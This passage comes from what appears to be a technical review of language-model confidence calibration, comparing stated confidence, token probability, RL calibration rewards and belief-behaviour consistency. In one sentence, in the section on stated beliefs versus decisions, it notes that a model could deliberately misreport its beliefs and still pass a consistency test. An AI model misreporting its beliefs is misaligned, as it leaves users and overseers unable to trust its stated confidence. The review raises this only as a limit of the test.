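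| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for accuracy only, plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the calibration reward hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without it). It reduced the ECE and also raised the AUROC, which a strictly increasing mapping of the scores cannot change. Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that analysis, the trained model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere.

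The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the training questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when the text lacked the answer. Noticing that the text lacks an answer may be easier than recognizing a gap in its own knowledge, which the model must do when answering from memory.

Training on mathematics transferred less well. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on SimpleQA, NQ-Open and TriviaQA. They compared Damani and colleagues' reward with their own, which also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. The table gives averages over the three factual datasets.

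| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy only | 40.3% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 40.2% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 41.2% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Both calibration rewards made the model much less overconfident about facts, but its confidence was still barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Always reporting the accuracy on each dataset as the confidence would have given an average Brier score of at most $0.412\times0.588=0.242$, better than RL-ARC's 0.27. A separate confidence estimator trained on mathematics also failed to transfer. For the same model, its AUROC was 0.72 on mathematics but averaged 0.51 over the three factual and three reasoning datasets.

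The extra term in RL-ARC has a side effect. It penalizes the gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a little algebra shows that the reward-maximizing report is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

so an answer with a 50% chance of being right should get a stated confidence of 40%. The combined reward is therefore no longer proper, and pays the model to understate its confidence. This doesn't explain most of the lower ECE, since Lee and Lee got slightly better calibration outside mathematics with only the penalty for wrong answers, which creates no such incentive by itself.

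Training on another domain needs no labelled factual questions. But if a couple of hundred are available, Platt scaling can correct the average confidence with far less computation, and the AUROC of 0.54 suggests that the trained model's scores do little more than get that average right. Training is more worthwhile when the training questions resemble those users will ask, because the model may then also get better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones.

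## Whether reports hold when the question is put differently

If a confidence score measures something stable in the model, it shouldn't depend on details that don't affect whether the answer is right, but it should change when the answer changes. Researchers have tested both expectations by keeping the question fixed and varying the prompt, the wording of the answer, the person the answer is attributed to, or the kind of reply they ask for.

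### The same answer after different prompts

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* compares stated confidence with token probability in five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four question-answering datasets. Each model answered a question and stated a probability in the same reply. The researchers kept the answer, its stated probability and its grade, then computed the answer's token score (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) after several prompts. Because they reused the same stated probabilities and grades, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 for every prompt.

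| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| With the rest of the original format | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| With the request for a probability (the original prompt) | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers much better than token probability does when they follow the bare question, but token probability ranks them better when they follow the prompt that produced them. Switching from the bare question to that prompt raised token probability's AUROC in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, it also changed which method ranked the answers better, by more than sampling error could explain.

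The instruction to give a short guess made the most difference, while the request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. This is probably because one answer can be worded in many ways. After a bare question, a chat model may start with "The capital of Australia is", so "Canberra" gets a low probability as the first word even if the model knows the answer. The instruction rules out most openings other than the answer itself. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both multiple-choice prompts asked for a single letter and changing the prompt had little effect on four of the five models.

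The token score's average ECE was 0.31 with both the bare question and the original prompt, but its mean was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. A recalibration mapping therefore has to be fitted with the same prompt that people will use to get the score. Fitting isotonic regression with one prompt and applying it with the other raised the Brier score by 0.12 to 0.15, compared with using the same prompt for both.

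The grading rule also affected the results. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of the datasets. The stricter rule changed the ECE difference between the two methods by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. Changing how ECE was estimated made little difference (at most 0.027 on average).

### Rewording the instruction and changing the answer

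Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and four factual datasets. They defined three measures, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence over ten wordings of the instruction, counting only answers with the same meaning. Stability is the same calculation for sampled answers that agree with one another, with the prompt fixed. Sensitivity measures how much the confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. The researchers sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and compute

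$$\bigl|\Delta(\text{largest},\text{smallest})-\Delta(\text{largest},\text{largest})\bigr|$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in confidence between answers from the two groups. Suppose a model answers "Vienna" nine times and "Graz" once. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, the sensitivity is 0. If it gives "Graz" 0.5 instead, the sensitivity is 0.4.

The table shows averages over the 11 models for two of the datasets.

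| Method | SciQ: robustness | SciQ: stability | SciQ: sensitivity | PopQA: robustness | PopQA: stability | PopQA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

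Stated confidence scores very well on the first two measures, but a model that wrote 95% after every answer would get a perfect 1 on both. The low sensitivity suggests that the numbers were steady largely because they hardly depended on the answer. Their ECE on PopQA was 0.61.

Sensitivity doesn't measure whether confidence moves in the right direction, and two different wrong answers may deserve the same low confidence. Random scores in a simulation had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ, but their stability was only 0.72.

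Token probability was robust in these tests, but its mean rose from 0.149 to 0.732 in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The choice of prompts can explain the difference. Xia and colleagues varied phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", but all ten of their prompts required a concise answer. They therefore never tested the effect of removing this kind of instruction, which made the most difference in the other study.

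*Same Answer, Different Confidence* also tested how stated confidence changes with the answer. The researchers wrote an answer after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability. TriviaQA lists several acceptable names for many answers, and models gave the main name 11.4 percentage points more confidence than the first alternative. Across all datasets, models gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The wrong answer got more confidence in 22% of these pairs, and the two got the same in 46%.

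Changing the name of a right answer therefore had a larger effect than replacing it with a wrong one. This is partly because the models often lacked the information to tell which of the two was correct. On questions where a plausible wrong answer was available, their own answers were right only 23.6% of the time. They may also have failed to link some of the alternative names to the right answers. Their confidence still depended partly on the answer, since answers taken from unrelated questions got 18% on average.

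### Whose answer it is

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) varied who appeared to have given the answer. They used MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and showed six open models each option in turn as the answer. The option appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when it appeared in the assistant's message.

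| Way of asking | Open models: confidence | Open models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| Phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

Models that simply deferred to users would have shown the opposite pattern. Gemma 3 12B, which readily gave way to contradictory advice in an earlier experiment, also became more confident when its own answer was visible.

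Exactly one of the four options is right, so coherent confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how the question was asked, the open models' average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

Part of the excess may come from the prompts rather than from incoherence, because the four confidences come from separate conversations, each of which implies that the model chose a different option. A model that usually gets 75% of such questions right, and relies only on the fact that it chose the answer, could reasonably report 75% in every conversation, for a total of 300%. The user version has a milder form of the same problem, because its prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", which normally precedes a correct answer. Asking about each option without saying that anyone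 chose it would test coherence more cleanly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. In their main test, three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its ECE. But the benefit persisted on open-ended MMLU questions, where the ECE for percentages was 0.148 lower on average with the answer in the user's message. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, so the change may lower every confidence score, as Platt scaling could, without making wrong answers easier to find. The two prompts also differ in wording as well as speaker, since one uses "your answer" and the other "the answer".

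The same experiments also compared the percentages each model stated before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier discussion of why stated confidence is too high lacked this comparison. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.39 before tuning and 0.55 after, or 0.61 after tuning with the usual chat format. Because only a quarter of the options were correct, errors this large must come mostly from overconfidence. Instruction tuning therefore seems to inflate the stated percentages as well as the token probabilities. It usually combines several kinds of training, though, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

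### Scores and forced choices

Like LifeEval, the Sys1Cal dataset has known probabilities that a model's reports can be checked against. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built it from 365 versions of 92 probability problems. One problem describes 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, so a randomly drawn object has a 0.8 probability of being the first kind. Porcedda gave the problems to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text, and averaged ten runs per item.

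Jev can answer in three formats. When it gave a direct probability that a statement was true, it was off by 0.082 on average. When it rated the statement on a ten-level scale from "completely false" to "completely true", its rating, converted to a number between 0 and 1, was off by 0.114. When it chose between "True" and "False", the probability of "True" was off by 0.236. The choice format was also the least consistent across equivalent versions of a problem, with an average difference of 0.100, compared with 0.044 for the direct probability.

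Porcedda suggests that a third share of probability, for "uncertain", disappears when the model has to choose. If $T$, $U$ and $F$ are the shares for true, uncertain and false, the choice format would give

$$P(\text{choose True})=\frac{T}{T+F}=\frac{T}{1-U}$$

With $T=0.40$, $U=0.37$ and $F=0.23$, the choice probability is 0.63, which makes a statement that is probably false look probably true. Porcedda took $T$ from the ten-level rating and fitted a curve for $U$. Reversing the distortion reduced the choices' average error from 0.236 to 0.120.

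Porcedda also reports that allowing for uncertainty raises median agreement with the true probability from 0.771 to 0.978. These figures aren't comparable, because in the second any true probability between $T$ and $T+U$ counts as perfect agreement, and this range is 29 percentage points wide on average.

The fitted curve shows that the choices are distorted in a regular way, but there are two reasons to doubt that the missing share means "I don't know". The problems supply all the information needed to calculate the answer, so a probability of 0.5 reflects chance rather than ignorance. The formula also takes the uncertain share entirely from "False". For a statement with a probability of 0.5, the fitted curve gives $U=0.34$ and $F=0.16$, and predicts that Jev will choose "True" with probability 0.76. If the uncertain share came equally from "True" and "False", the predicted probability would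 stay at 0.5.

A preference for the word "True", or for the second option in the list, would explain the asymmetry more simply. Reversing the options and negating the statements would test this. Porcedda treats the results as evidence, but not proof, of the hidden third value.

### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

Another way to check a reported probability is to see whether the model acts on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models rated their confidence and could also decline to answer. Their ratings predicted when they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for a second, calibrated confidence score. The calibrated score also provided information that the ratings did not. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and the ratings were worse than the calibrated score at separating right answers from wrong ones.

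*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) shifted Gemma 4 31B's activations along a direction associated with its stated confidence, after removing the part of that direction shared with token probability. Shifting towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The internal state behind the stated confidence therefore seems to influence whether the model abstains, even if that state is a poor guide to correctness.

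*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information the model uses to decide. Models estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a probability of 30% but diagnoses only the first. If the first group turns out to have the condition more often, the model's decisions contained information missing from the stated probability.

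Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The average reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Rounding and random variation could produce some of this even if the model had only one belief. For example, a model that rounds 28% and 32% to 30% may still treat the two patients differently. Finding no reduction wouldn't prove honesty either, since Yamin and colleagues note that a model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass the test.

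In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) dealt with noisy reports by treating a model's belief as a hidden quantity that no single reply measures exactly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, ratings, decisions and bets.

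Some of the decisions were equivalent. If a bet wins $r$ points when an event happens and loses one point otherwise, its expected value is positive when

$$pr-(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad p>\frac{1}{r+1}$$

At $r=2$, the model should accept the bet whenever it assigns the event a probability above 33%. Another prompt included an instruction to act above 33%, and in a third, missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. A consistent model that only maximizes its expected score would make the same decision under all three prompts.

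The researchers then fitted one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case, and assumed that the log-odds of each decision rise in a straight line with the log-odds of $z$:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})}=a_j+b_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad b_j>0$$

Each prompt has its own constants $a_j$ and $b_j$, which stay the same for every case. To test the fit, the researchers estimated $z$ from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together.

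Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. It inferred each model's belief from the threshold at which the model's decision switched, and compared this with the probability the model reported. The two agreed more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and a version of Qwen 3.6 that didn't reason before answering. The comparison left out cases in which a model switched back and forth, so it couldn't detect that kind of inconsistency.

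### One belief or several

These results have two possible explanations. A model may have no single underlying estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and may produce a new estimate for every prompt. Or it may have one underlying estimate that it reports inaccurately under some prompts.

Smolin and Wilder provide the strongest evidence that a model's outputs reflect a single belief, because one number per case was enough to predict many kinds of output. But they define belief by its usefulness for prediction, and their result would look much the same if the model had no stored belief and worked out a similar estimate from the case description each time. They also didn't ask about the model's own factual answers. The clearest signs of inconsistency come from factual questions, but mostly in smaller models, so the difference in consistency could be due to the subject or to the models'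 ability.

The change in token probabilities is weaker evidence against a single belief than it looks. It was more than a change of scale, because it reordered the answers. But token probability measures how likely certain words are and doesn't directly measure belief. The effect of alternative names on stated confidence is stronger evidence, at least where the model knows that both names refer to the same thing.

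One possibility between the two readings is that a model holds a range of probabilities and uses the lower end when it has to bet. This would fit the earlier finding that models' answers tend to match the option with the highest lower probability. Such a model would look inconsistent when it refuses a bet that its stated probability seems to favour. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as another explanation for such refusals.

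A model might also form a belief during one conversation and a different one in the next. Smolin and Wilder examined this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampling several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The belief that best predicts a decision may therefore belong to a particular conversation rather than to the network as a whole.

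Repeated measurements could help separate these readings for factual questions. Researchers would fix a set of answers and ask about each one several times under every prompt. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the correlations between repeated replies to the first and second prompt. If the random errors are independent, the correlation between the two prompts should be

$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between whatever the two prompts measure. If $r=0.6$ and both repeat correlations are also 0.6, then $\rho=1$, and noise alone explains the disagreement. If both repeat correlations are 0.95, $\rho$ is only 0.63, and the prompts measure partly different things. Researchers should use ranks for this, because a prompt that merely stretches or compresses the scale would otherwise lower the correlation. The correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between stated ratings and the other confidence score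 would be strong evidence of two separate signals if both scores repeat reliably.

Agreement between prompts still wouldn't show that the replies share an internal cause. To test that, researchers would have to change the model's internal state and measure the effect on each kind of reply. The Gemma 4 experiment did this for abstention. A fuller version would also record the model's stated probability, its bets, and its confidence in the same answer when a user proposes it. If one belief causes all of these, they should change together, by amounts that researchers could predict from each prompt's usual distortion. If the stated probability changed but the bets didn't, the two would have at least partly separate causes.
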